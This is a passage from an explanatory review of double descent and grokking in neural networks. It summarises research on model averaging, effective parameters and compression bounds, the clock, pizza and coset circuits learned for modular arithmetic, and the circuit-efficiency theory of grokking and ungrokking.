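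V(start)/K + V(data)/M + V(interaction)/(KM)

Either kind of averaging should therefore lower the peak. Averaging over five starts with a single training set cuts the interaction to a fifth but leaves V(data) unchanged. Simulations of the random-feature model matched these curves. The formula also implies that, for a fixed number of networks, varying the starts is usually better when the networks are narrow, and varying the data is usually better when they are wide.

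For deep networks the evidence is less direct. The ResNet experiment came before the theory, and its five ResNets differed in both their random label noise and their starting weights, so it cannot separate the effects of the two. Umar and colleagues made a cleaner comparison by training networks on the same noisy labels and varying only the starting weights. They checked whether images with similar hidden-layer representations in one network also had similar representations in another. Agreement was poor near the peak in test error and almost perfect in very large networks. This would be expected if the starting weights matter most near the threshold, although they did not measure the interaction itself.

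### Averaging deep networks

*Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression* (Cheng and Spiegel, 2026) compares an ordinary trained network, which uses one setting of the parameters, with a Bayesian predictor, which averages over all settings. The average gives more weight to settings that fit the training data and were plausible beforehand. The paper draws on universal compression, the study of how compactly one can encode data without knowing the process that generated them. Compression is related to prediction because a predictor with a lower loss can encode the data in fewer bits.

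They prove that the amount by which the network's test loss exceeds the lowest possible loss is at most the sum of four terms:

- the change in this excess loss when the true data source is replaced by the closest one that the model family can represent
- the unavoidable cost of not knowing the right parameters, even for the best possible predictor
- the extra cost of an imperfect choice of which parameters are plausible beforehand
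- the cost of using one trained network instead of the Bayesian average

The unavoidable loss cannot fall when a model family grows to include more possibilities, so it cannot produce a second descent. Cheng and Spiegel suspect that the second descent comes from the last term, the gap between a single network and the average.

They tested this on CIFAR-10 with five-layer convolutional networks. Computing an exact Bayesian average is infeasible for such networks, so they approximated it by adding random noise to every training step, which keeps the parameters moving among good settings instead of converging to one. They did eight of these noisy training runs for each width and averaged the predictions. With 20% label noise, the test loss of ordinary networks had the usual peak, but the test loss of the averaged predictions had no pronounced peak.

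Another experiment used random labels for all the images. The best predictor then gives each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1, for a loss of ln 10 = 2.303. Every network in the family can do this if its last layer is zero, so the first of the four terms is zero. At one width near the threshold, ordinary networks had an average loss of 8.659 because they were confidently wrong about new images, while the Bayesian average had a loss of 2.303. A predictor that had learned nothing would have done equally well, so the flat curve for the Bayesian average is weak evidence of how well averaging works on learnable data. It does show that averaging avoids the false confidence that causes the peak.

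Besides averaging, their approximate Bayesian method favors parameters near their prior values, much as weight decay favors small ones. Averaging ordinary networks helps to separate these two effects. With 20% noise, averaging 32 networks removed the peak in classification error. With random labels, averaging 16 networks made the peak in the loss smaller but did not remove it. Adlam and Pennington's formula would suggest roughly this result, because averaging over a finite number of starts reduces the interaction without eliminating it.

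The peak thus depends on how one uses the trained networks as well as on their size. Cheng and Spiegel did not measure the individual terms of their bound for these networks, so they have not shown that the gap is the largest term in general. They also could not show that their chains had converged to the true Bayesian average. They credit Wilson and Izmailov with observing the disappearance of the peak in 2020, so it was not a new prediction.

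### Two kinds of complexity on one axis

*A U-turn on Double Descent* (Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar, 2023) questions the use of parameter count as the horizontal axis of the double descent graph. The paper reexamines the experiments of Belkin and colleagues that did not use neural networks, beginning with decision trees. A decision tree sorts examples into groups, called leaves, through a series of tests. Belkin and colleagues first enlarged the model by allowing more leaves. Once each leaf contained examples of only one class, the tree could not usefully grow any further, so they added parameters by averaging the predictions of several full-sized trees. The second descent began exactly where they switched from growing one tree to averaging many.

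Curth and colleagues varied the size and number of trees separately. With the number of trees fixed, test error followed a U-shaped curve or leveled off as the trees grew. With the size fixed, error only fell as they added more trees. They could move or remove the peak in test error by switching earlier from growing the trees to adding more. They found the same pattern in boosting, which builds a sequence of small trees that each correct the errors of the previous ones.

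In linear regression the switch is harder to see, because the only visible change is the number of features. Up to n features, each one adds a weight that the data determine. Past n, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to an ordinary regression on n combinations of the features, so additional features only improve the combinations. Curth and colleagues separated the two processes by choosing how many combinations the regression could use. This let them move the peak and even produce several peaks, including in models that never fit their training data exactly. Their account is compatible with the one based on singular values, since they also show that the additional features make small singular values less of a problem.

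They propose a different measure of complexity. In all three methods, a prediction is a weighted sum of the training labels. The effective number of parameters is

n × (average over new inputs of the sum of the squared weights)

A method that averages the labels of the k nearest of n training examples gives each a weight of 1/k, so it has n/k effective parameters. With 10,000 examples, it has 10,000 effective parameters when k = 1 and 2,000 when k = 5. In the experiments with trees, boosting and regression, the number of effective parameters stopped rising at the switch from one way of adding parameters to another, and then fell. When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against effective parameters, the whole curve, including the second descent, was U-shaped.

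This U is less surprising than it looks. For linear regression with label noise of variance s², the variance of the predictions is s² times the effective number of parameters divided by n, so

excess risk = bias² + s² × (effective parameters)/n

The quantity on the horizontal axis is therefore part of the error on the vertical axis, but it does not determine that error. In the isotropic linear regression example, the excess risk is 1 at g = 0.5 and 3.5 at g = 2, although the effective number of parameters is n in both cases. The experiments that moved the peak are stronger evidence because they changed the supposed cause and obtained the result that the explanation implies.

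Curth and colleagues deliberately left deep networks out of this analysis. Widening a network changes both what it can fit and which solution training finds, with no obvious point where one process stops and the other starts. Extending the account to networks would require finding two such quantities and varying them separately. They suggested starting with the known links between random-feature models and two-layer networks.

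### Does older theory already cover this?

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that double descent and benign overfitting do not require a new theory of generalization. His main idea is a soft inductive bias, which means allowing very flexible solutions but preferring simple ones that fit the data equally well.

For example, he fits polynomials with a penalty that gets stronger for higher powers. With this penalty, a polynomial of degree 15 can follow a complicated curve when fitting the data requires it, and otherwise stays close to a simple one. In his three test problems, it did at least as well as both a degree-2 polynomial and an unpenalized degree-15 polynomial, whatever the amount of data.

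The formal part of the argument uses a bound that is decades old in its basic form. For an error rate between 0 and 1, and with probability at least 1 − δ,

test error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)]

where P is the weight that a researcher gives to the trained model before seeing the data. If models that compress to short files get more weight, ln(1/P) is roughly 0.69 times the length of the file in bits. Take 50,000 training images and δ = 0.01. If a network fits them perfectly and compresses to 1,000 bytes, its test error is at most about 24%. At 10,000 bytes the limit is about 74%, and at 100,000 bytes the bound is useless. The number of parameters does not appear in the formula, so a larger network can have a better guarantee if it compresses to a shorter file.

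This predicts that a network with a short compressed file and low training error will generalize, and suggests that networks should become simpler in this sense during the second descent. As evidence, Wilson points to effective dimensionality, roughly the number of directions in parameter space that the training data determine. It closely tracks the second descent in both a ResNet and a linear model with random features. But Curth and colleagues argue that this measure cannot explain double descent in linear regression, because it does not fall once there are more parameters than examples.

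Even if Wilson is right, the bound does not predict where the peak will be or how high. It is an upper limit, so a network with a long compressed file may still generalize well, and it can be calculated only after the network has been trained and compressed. His argument shows that the second descent is consistent with older theory, but not that the theory would have led anyone to expect it.

### Language models

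Standard studies of how language models improve with size have generally not found double descent. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite Kaplan and colleagues (2020), Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) and a study of image-classification transformers. They suggest that common training practices such as early stopping may be the reason. Another possible reason, based on the EMC hypothesis, is that a model trained on most of its text only once cannot fit that text exactly, so it stays well below the threshold. In contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues made many passes over the same few thousand sentences when training their small translation transformers.

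If that is correct, repeating part of the training text should bring the effect back. For *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022), Hernandez and colleagues trained language models on text that was mostly unique but included a small fraction repeated many times. For some amounts of repetition, test loss rose partway through training before falling again. In one case, they repeated 0.1% of the data 100 times, which made repeated text about a tenth of the training total. A model with 800 million parameters then performed only as well as one with 400 million.

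The damage was greatest at intermediate amounts of repetition. Hernandez and colleagues suspected that in this range the model can memorize the repeated text, but only by using a large share of its capacity. They also found that repetition disproportionately harmed the model's ability to copy from earlier text and the induction heads that help it do so.

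## Grokking: the algorithm found inside the network

In the best-known run by Power and colleagues, a small transformer trained on half of all possible problems in division modulo 97, where numbers wrap around after 96 as hours do on a clock. Within 1,000 training steps, it answered nearly all of these problems correctly. Its accuracy on the other half barely improved until about step 100,000, and the model needed close to a million steps to get nearly all of them right.

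The network received each number as a separate symbol, with nothing to show that 5 comes after 4, and had to fill in the blanks of a table. Two tables are therefore the same problem if renaming the symbols turns one into the other. For example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7, so replacing each number with its exponent turns multiplication modulo 7 into addition modulo 6. Since 2 = 3² and 6 = 3³ (modulo 7), multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5. Division becomes subtraction in the same way, and Power and colleagues found that the two needed about the same amount of training data.

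The delay typically occurred when the training set was barely large enough for the network to generalize. With more data, the training and test curves stayed closer together. For one task, combining rearrangements of five objects, the median time to generalize rose by 40–50% for each percentage point of data removed when the network had 25–30% of the table. Going from 30% to 25% would therefore make generalization take five to eight times as long, although the time needed to fit the training set hardly changed. On some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the network never generalized within the training budget, even with 95% of the table.

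Power and colleagues also plotted the output weights of trained networks. For modular addition, the numbers sometimes lay around a circle, but the researchers did not work out how a network might use such a circle to add.

### Addition as rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out the algorithm in detail in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using weight decay and training on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network reads two numbers and an equals sign, then outputs a logit for each of the 113 possible answers. It soon fit the training pairs but generalized only after around 10,000 epochs.

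The algorithm turns each number into a rotation. At frequency k, adding 1 means turning through k/113 of a full circle, or an angle of w = 2πk/113. Adding 113 makes k full turns, which brings the network back to where it started, so the wrapping-around takes care of itself. For each of a few frequencies, the network does the following:

1. It represents a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb).
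2. It combines these into the cosine and sine of the total angle:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For each possible answer c, it turns back by wc and adds cos(w(a + b − c)) to the logit of c.

The second step requires multiplying a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. An attention head can do this because it multiplies the information it copies by an attention weight, and both can depend on the input. The MLP performs the remaining computation in this step.

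The cosine in the third step equals 1 when c is the right answer and less than 1 otherwise. Take 3 + 6 modulo 7, where the answer is 2, and use frequencies 1, 2 and 3:

| answer c | frequency 1 | frequency 2 | frequency 3 | sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| **2** | **1** | **1** | **1** | **3** |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
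| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

Any one frequency alone would pick out the right answer, but only by a margin of 0.38. With all three, the cosines add up at the right answer and mostly cancel everywhere else, so the margin grows to 3.5.

A single frequency works much less well modulo 113. At frequency 14, a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the right one. Frequency 35 rules out that answer by giving it −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 still scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but frequency 52 gives it −0.65. The network studied by Nanda and colleagues used five of the 56 possible frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

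### Testing the algorithm

Nanda and colleagues found the five key frequencies in the weights. They then fitted the network's logits, about 1.4 million numbers, with a weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)). The sum explained 95% of the variance. Replacing the logits with the fitted formula cut the test loss by about 80%.

The good fit might still have been a coincidence, so they also intervened on the network. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. They also removed the ten directions in the MLP's output that carry the cosines and sines of the key frequencies. The loss rose to 5.27, above the 4.73 that comes from giving all 113 answers equal probability.

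These results follow from the algorithm, and an explanation that identified the wrong frequencies would have failed the tests. Four more networks, trained from other random starts, each used three or four key frequencies, generally different ones, and removing them made performance worse than chance, as it had in the first network. Nanda and colleagues concluded that every network they trained with weight decay had learned some version of the same algorithm if it generalized, including two-layer networks and networks that added modulo 53 or 109.

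### Restricted and excluded loss

Once Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network saved during training. They defined two progress measures to do this.

**Restricted loss** is the loss after keeping only a constant and the terms in cos(w(a + b)) and sin(w(a + b)) for the key frequencies in the logits. It measures how well the rotation circuit would do alone.

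**Excluded loss** is the loss on the training examples after removing only the key frequencies. Memorized answers should be spread over all frequencies, so removing a few makes little difference to a network that has memorized them. A network that relies on rotation will do badly, even on its training examples.

The two measures divide training into three phases:

| phase | epochs | test loss | excluded loss | restricted loss |
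|---|---|---|---|---|
| memorization | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | high | rises | starts to fall |
| cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | drops suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

During circuit formation, the network gradually replaces memorized answers with rotation, though the training and test losses hardly move. The test loss stays high because the remaining memorized solution interferes with the new circuit on unseen sums. If researchers remove the frequencies that the circuit doesn't use, the network generalizes earlier. Weight decay favors the circuit because the circuit needs smaller weights than memorization does. During cleanup, weight decay removes the rest of the memorized solution, and the test loss drops.

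In grokking, the jump in test performance comes at the end of a gradual change that lasts for thousands of epochs, though the name suggests a sudden insight. The test curve alone does not show this gradual change.

The measures are hard to use for prediction because they require the key frequencies of the finished network. Nanda and colleagues mention that one can instead compute the excluded loss separately for each of the 56 frequencies and take the largest value. This gave broadly similar curves, and a researcher who already expects the network to use rotations could compute it during training. She could then detect that a circuit is forming, but not predict when the test loss will drop. Five networks with the same design all finished memorizing by about epoch 1,400, but they formed their circuits and cleaned up at different times. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot predict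 when the transition will happen.

The algorithm also does not explain the delay by itself, because networks trained on 60% or more of the pairs learned the same algorithm but generalized immediately.

### Clocks and pizzas

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that small changes to a network can lead it to learn a different algorithm. They call the rotation algorithm the "clock" and the alternative the "pizza".

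A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the midpoint between a and b. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. Both pairs add up to 4 on the clock. So do 6 and 10, but their midpoint lies in the opposite direction, on the same line through the center. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network finds the answer by identifying which line the midpoint is on. This requires absolute values, which an MLP can compute easily, but doesn't require multiplying a by b.

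The method has a weak spot. The midpoint of 5 and 11 is the exact center of the clock, and so is the midpoint of 1 and 7, although the two sums are different. In general, the midpoint is closer to the center, and harder to read, when a and b are farther apart on the circle. The logit that one frequency contributes is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where the second factor is the clock's formula. In the modulo 7 example, the right answer to 3 + 6 now scores 0.22 + 0.90 + 0.62 = 1.75. This is still the highest of the seven scores, but the right answer to 1 + 1 scores 3. A pizza network should therefore be less confident about some sums than others, in a pattern that depends on a − b. A clock network should not show this pattern.

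Zhong and colleagues tested this on addition modulo 59 by cutting a network's embeddings down to one circle at a time. In a transformer whose attention weights they held constant, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the logits and the clock formula about 75%. The network got 33% of sums right with one circle and 91% with three, because different circles do poorly on different sums.

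The clock formula explains three quarters of the variance even in a network that does not use the clock, and removing the key frequencies would ruin a pizza network as well. The earlier tests are therefore evidence that the network uses circles, but they cannot show how it combines the two numbers, which the dependence on a − b can reveal.

Zhong and colleagues could also steer which algorithm a network learned by varying a setting that blends fixed attention with ordinary learned attention. Networks tended to learn the pizza when attention was mostly fixed and the clock when it was mostly learned, with a sharp transition in between. Wider networks needed more learned attention before they switched to the clock. This fits the mechanism, because the clock needs attention for its multiplication, while a wider network has a more capable MLP.

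Some networks appeared to combine the two algorithms, and many used neither. Of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy, only 34% had circular embeddings by Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion. The share was between 6% and 12% for transformers with two to four layers. In some of the others, the embeddings lay along a line or a more complicated curve, which the researchers left for later study.

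### The dispute over permutations

Addition modulo 113 is an example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements that meets certain conditions. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks use a generalization of the rotation algorithm for every finite group. Their main example was the group of 120 permutations, or rearrangements, of five objects. Combining two permutations means doing one and then the other, and unlike in addition, the order matters.

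In this algorithm, the network assigns a matrix to each permutation so that multiplying two matrices corresponds to combining the two permutations. (For modular addition, the matrices are rotations.) It multiplies the matrices for a and b, multiplies the product by the inverse of the matrix for each candidate answer c, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal of the result. This sum, called the trace, is largest when c is right. For one common choice of 4×4 matrices, the trace is the number of objects that c puts in the same place as the right answer, minus 1. The right answer scores 4, an answer that differs by a single swap scores 2, and an answer that puts every object in the wrong place scores −1.

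A group can have several suitable sets of matrices, just as modular addition has several frequencies. In their main network, Chughtai and colleagues found the 4×4 set and a simpler one that records only whether a permutation is made of an even or odd number of swaps. The traces of these two sets explained 85% of the variance in the logits. Removing the 4×4 products from the MLP raised the loss from almost zero to 7.55, far worse than guessing. Training again went through memorization, circuit formation and cleanup. But across 50 random starts, networks differed in which sets of matrices they learned and how many. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the general algorithm is predictable but its details in any one network are largely arbitrary.

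Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network on the same task and found a different algorithm. Individual neurons took only a few distinct values, and these depended on simple facts about the two permutations. Suppose that the network has to combine b with a, carrying out b first. The result moves object 1 to place 5 if b moves object 1 to some place m, and a moves whatever is in place m to place 5. A neuron can check this with one number from each input:

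| m | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| number from a | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| number from b | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The two numbers cancel exactly when the two values of m match. One neuron responds to positive totals and another to negative ones, so both stay at zero only if the combined permutation moves object 1 to place 5. There are 25 such facts (five objects and five places), and together they identify every permutation. The set of permutations that move object 1 to place 5 is a coset, a subgroup shifted by one of the group's elements. According to Stander and colleagues, the networks use cosets of many subgroups.

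The logits do not show which explanation is correct. If the detectors worked perfectly, the network could lower the score of each answer c by one for every object that c puts in the wrong place. Apart from a constant, this gives the same score as the trace of the 4×4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues could therefore predict the logits well, and predict the effect of removing the right components, whether or not the neurons multiply matrices.

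The neurons are more informative. The coset account explains why almost every neuron takes a small number of values, and how neurons that can only add their inputs and cut off negative totals manage to combine two permutations. Chughtai and colleagues could not explain 12% of the variance in the main group of neurons, and could only suggest that it was a side effect of the multiplication. This favors cosets as a description of the individual steps. But Stander and colleagues needed extensive work to understand why two teams had interpreted the same setup so differently, and they concluded that it is "incredibly difficult" to be confident in such interpretations, even for a task as well understood as this one.

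### One abstract algorithm

Cosets cannot directly explain addition modulo 113. Because 113 is prime, the group's only subgroups are itself and {0}, so it has no useful cosets. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) uses approximate cosets instead.

The explanation starts from the Chinese remainder theorem. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7, and remainder 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, and the two cosets have only one number in common. This works because 91 = 7 × 13. A prime modulus has no such factors, but each frequency still narrows the answer to a set of candidates.

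For example, in the modulo 7 table above, frequency 1 gives positive scores to the answers 1, 2 and 3 for the sum 3 + 6. Frequency 2 gives them to 2, 5 and 6, and frequency 3 to 0, 2 and 4. Only 2, the correct answer, is in all three sets. McCracken and colleagues argue that clock networks, pizza networks and plain MLPs all work this way and differ only in how they compute the sets.

Under their theory, the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Suppose we choose frequencies at random and want at least an even chance that the right answer's score exceeds every other answer's by at least a tenth of the right answer's score. By their formula, four frequencies are enough for modulus 113, and six for a modulus ten times as large. They trained clock networks, pizza networks and MLPs on moduli of very different sizes, both prime and composite, and a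 logarithmic curve fitted the number of frequencies very well. The theorem only gives a sufficient number of frequencies, so networks could have used many more. For example, an MLP with one hidden layer and no trainable embeddings learns about n/2 frequencies for modulus n.

Whether the clock and the pizza are one algorithm or two depends on what researchers want to predict. The abstract version covers more networks and gives the approximate number of frequencies. Researchers still need the more detailed accounts to predict which sums a pizza network will answer with the lowest confidence, or what will happen if someone fixes the attention weights.

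### Computing the solution before training

Researchers found the clock, the pizza and the coset circuit by studying networks after training. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used the structure of the task to calculate in advance what a network's embeddings would have to contain. For modular addition, their calculation gives the cosine and sine of a frequency. For permutations of five objects, it gives two candidates, each a 16-dimensional subspace of the 120-dimensional space of possible embeddings. They also cite 2025 work by Wu and colleagues that reconciles the matrix and coset accounts.

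When the modulus is 113, all 56 frequencies meet the requirements equally well, so the calculation does not determine which five a network will use. But it does allow predictions about interventions. When Jeong and colleagues confined the embeddings to the right subspace from the start, the median time to generalize on the permutation task fell from 64,050 steps to 150. They also confined networks to subspaces in which certain permutations are indistinguishable. Before training, they calculated the maximum accuracy each restriction would allow. A network that could distinguish only even from odd permutations, for example, could be right at most 1 time in 60. The networks' accuracy stopped at the calculated limits.

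They made some progress on timing as well. Let α be the share of the initial embedding that lies in the right subspace, measured by squared length. For a random start, this is about 16/120, or 0.13. Before seeing the data, they listed five candidate formulas for the number of steps to generalization. The one they expected to fit was

steps = t₀ + C/α^p

where t₀, C and p are constants. They fitted it to networks that they had started closer to the right subspace, then used it to predict the median for ordinary networks. It gave 63,158 steps, within 1.4% of the actual 64,050, while the other four formulas were off by at least 29%. To get the constants, however, they first had to train other networks on the same task. And the ordinary networks took anywhere from 27,600 to 160,500 steps, so even an accurate median says little about when a particular network will grok.

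## Grokking: why generalization comes late

A network that has memorized its training set already gets every training answer right, so it isn't obvious why further training would change it. The rotation algorithm is what the network eventually learns, but it doesn't explain why the network replaces its memorized answers or why that takes so long. Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, proposed that the general rule needs smaller parameters than the memorized answers but takes longer to learn. They used this idea to predict two effects that, to their knowledge, nobody had reported.

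### Circuit efficiency

A network can keep lowering its training loss after it reaches perfect training accuracy. If the right answer already has the highest logit, doubling all the logits makes the network more confident and lowers the loss. But larger logits generally require larger parameters, which weight decay penalizes. Training settles where these two effects balance.

Varma and colleagues suppose that the network contains a memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit, whose logits add. A circuit's efficiency is the size of the logit it produces per unit of parameter norm. If the generalizing circuit is more efficient, the optimizer can keep the logits large with a lower norm penalty by shifting parameter norm from the memorizing circuit to the generalizing one. Test performance then improves as a side effect.

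On this account, three ingredients are enough for grokking:

1. There is a generalizing circuit that does well on all examples, as well as a memorizing circuit that does well only on the training set.
2. The generalizing circuit is more efficient.
3. The network learns the generalizing circuit more slowly.

Without the second ingredient, weight decay would not favor a switch. Without the third, the network would generalize from the start.

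### A simulation with two lookup tables

To check this, Varma and colleagues built a simulation in which two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits. Both tables give the right answer on training examples, but on test examples the memorizing table confidently gives a wrong one. Training adjusts only the strength of each table, w_G for the generalizing one and w_M for the memorizing one. The logit of the right answer on a training example is w_G + w_M, and the weight decay penalty is proportional to

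(P_G · w_G^(1/κ))² + (P_M · w_M^(1/κ))²

Here P_G and P_M are the parameter norms that the tables need at strength 1. The number κ describes how fast logits grow with the parameters: multiplying every parameter by c multiplies the logits by c^κ. In the main simulation P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2. Suppose the total logit has to be 9:

| w_G | w_M | penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 156 |
| 9 | 0 | 39 |
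| 8 | 1 | 36 |

The last row shows the split with the lowest total penalty. The memorizing table keeps a small share because each table's penalty rises faster than its logit, so the first unit of strength adds little penalty even for an inefficient circuit. On a test example, the right answer is still favored 8 to 1. If κ were 2 or more, the lowest-penalty solution would use only the more efficient table.

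To control the speed of learning, the researchers made each strength the product of two numbers. Each number grows at a rate that depends on the other, so their product grows slowly at first if both are small. One number started at zero for both tables, while the other started at 1 for the memorizing table and 0.005 for the generalizing one. The memorizing table took over first. By about step 2,500 the generalizing table had begun to grow noticeably, and it then replaced the memorizing one, so the test loss fell late, as in grokking. When the researchers raised P_G to 4, which made the generalizing table less efficient than the memorizing one, the test loss never fell. When they instead gave both tables the same starting values, the test loss fell immediately.

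The simulation shows that the three ingredients are sufficient, but Varma and colleagues built the slow start in by hand. On Daniel Filan's podcast AXRP, Varma suggested a reason for it, based on earlier work by Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris. A network can memorize one example at a time, and each one lowers the loss immediately, but a general algorithm has several parts that are of little use separately. For example, turning numbers into cosines and sines does not help until later layers can combine them.

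### The critical data size

Whether the generalizing circuit is more efficient should depend on the amount of training data. Suppose a network has learned D examples and a researcher adds one more. If the network already gets the new example right, it can keep the same parameters, and therefore the same parameter norm. If it gets the example wrong, it has to change, but the change should not make it more efficient, because a more efficient circuit that fits all D + 1 examples also fits the first D, and training should already have favored it.

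A memorizing circuit has to change for nearly every added example, so it becomes less efficient as the data grow, while the general rule stays equally efficient. Varma and colleagues assume that memorizing is more efficient when there are only a handful of examples. If the table of possible problems is large enough, the two efficiencies must then cross at some dataset size, which they call the critical data size. Weight decay favors memorization below this size and the general rule above it.

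Doubling the strength of weight decay doubles the penalty on both circuits, so the same circuit still has the smaller penalty. The strength should therefore affect how fast the network switches circuits, but not the dataset size at which the two penalties are equal.

Varma and colleagues first tested the claim about efficiency using one-layer transformers and addition modulo 113. To get networks that only memorize, they trained on random labels, which follow no rule. To get networks that only generalize, they used large training sets and checked that rotations accounted for more than 95% of the size of the logits. To produce the same logit, memorizing networks needed a larger parameter norm as the training set grew, but generalizing networks did not.

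Efficiency also varied a lot between random initializations, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than generalizing ones. Random labels are an imperfect substitute for real sums because a network that memorizes real sums can use the fact that a + b = b + a, which makes its task easier.

### Ungrokking

If a network that has grokked continues training on a subset smaller than the critical size, memorizing becomes more efficient than generalizing. The network should therefore lose its ability to generalize, even though all its training examples are still correct. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking.

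They trained networks on all 12,769 sums and then continued training them on subsets of between 390 and 1,494. With the smallest subsets, test accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero while training accuracy stayed perfect. Final test accuracy changed sharply with subset size, though some networks in between ended at middling accuracy. Many of the nine other tasks they tried, which included combining permutations, also showed ungrokking.

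Researchers have long known that networks forget old tasks when they train on new ones (catastrophic forgetting), but here the researchers only removed training examples. The result also counts against explanations in which a network groks because it finally finds a good representation of the numbers, or because it wanders at random until it hits the general solution. As Varma pointed out to Filan, a network that ungroks already had both the representation and the solution, so these explanations give no reason for it to leave that solution.

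As predicted, the final accuracy after ungrokking also did not depend on the strength of weight decay. The curves for different strengths almost coincided for addition and most of the other tasks. The prediction was risky because weight decay drives the switch to the general rule, and one could easily have guessed that more of it would protect the rule when data are scarce.

### Semi-grokking

Near the critical size, the two circuits are about equally efficient. If κ = 1.2, the formula from the simulation would then give them equal strengths, and the network should show semi-grokking, reaching only middling test accuracy after the usual delay. If κ is 2 or more, one circuit would take over completely, so the theory allows either outcome.

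Varma and colleagues trained ten networks from scratch at each of 20 data sizes between 1,500 and 2,050 sums, or 12–16% of the table. At least 6 of the 200 runs clearly showed semi-grokking at the end of training, and one settled at 83% test accuracy. Many others paused at middling accuracy before generalizing fully. One network with 1,532 training sums stayed near 55% for 10 million epochs before its parameter norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100%.

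The researchers suspect that this network had found a more efficient version of the general circuit, and that many of the semi-grokked runs would have generalized fully with more training. If so, some of the middling results are long pauses before full generalization rather than the stable balance the theory predicts. The networks that ungrokked to middling accuracy may be better evidence for that balance, because training converges much faster when it starts from a grokked network.

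The two experiments give different critical sizes. Some networks reached about 70% accuracy with roughly 2,000 examples when trained from scratch, but with only 800–1,000 when they started from a grokked network. If the threshold depended only on the efficiency of the two circuits, it would be the same in both cases. Varma and colleagues concede that the critical data size is an "oversimplified concept", because the starting point and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds.

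### Grading the predictions

The delay was known before the theory, which accounts for it by assuming that the general circuit is slow to learn. Power and colleagues had also already found that generalization requires enough data, but the theory offers a reason.

Ungrokking is a much better test of the theory. Varma and colleagues derived a new effect of an intervention. They also derived two details, the sharp transition and its independence from weight decay, either of which could have been wrong. Semi-grokking was also new, but it is weaker evidence. They acknowledge that the theory did not strictly imply it, so its absence would not have refuted the theory.

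The theory does not reach the fifth grade, which requires predicting the size, place or time of an effect in a new system. Varma agreed with Filan that it cannot predict the data size at which the transition occurs. It also does not predict the time to grok, or explain why this time grows faster than exponentially as the training set shrinks. The simplified model also wrongly predicts that test accuracy jumps from 0% to 100% when the general circuit's logit overtakes the memorizing circuit's. In real networks, accuracy passes through intermediate values because the general circuit is more confident about some examples than others.

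### Grokking without weight decay

The most obvious objection is that networks sometimes grok without weight decay, as Power and colleagues had already observed. Varma and colleagues still defend their explanation but accept that it is incomplete. They speculate that something else also favors efficient circuits, such as gradient descent's own tendency toward certain solutions. If this effect adds to that of weight decay, weaker weight decay would slow grokking without preventing it, which is what researchers observe.

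This reply makes the theory harder to refute unless someone specifies the other effect and measures efficiency in terms of that effect. Filan suggested testing whether a network that grokked without weight decay still ungroks when its training set becomes small enough. Varma agreed that the theory predicts it should, but neither knew of anyone who had tried it.

*Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability* (2025) notes that grokking can occur without regularization if the data set is large enough, but that regularization seems necessary when the data are barely sufficient. This would fit a weak implicit preference for efficient circuits, since the advantage of the general rule grows with the amount of data. However, the paper attributes failures to grok without regularization to rounding errors.

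Weight decay can also favor the wrong solution. *Grokking Beyond the Euclidean Norm of Model Parameters* (2025) describes a problem in which the solution with the smallest parameter norm only memorizes, so the norm cannot indicate grokking. The efficiency theory would not predict grokking from weight decay in this case, because it requires the generalizing circuit to be more efficient than the memorizing one. The theorem behind the simulation also covers penalties on other measures of parameter size, and changing the penalty can change which circuit is more efficient.

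### Later evidence

No other team appears to have published a direct replication of the ungrokking or semi-grokking experiments, but several studies are relevant to parts of the theory.

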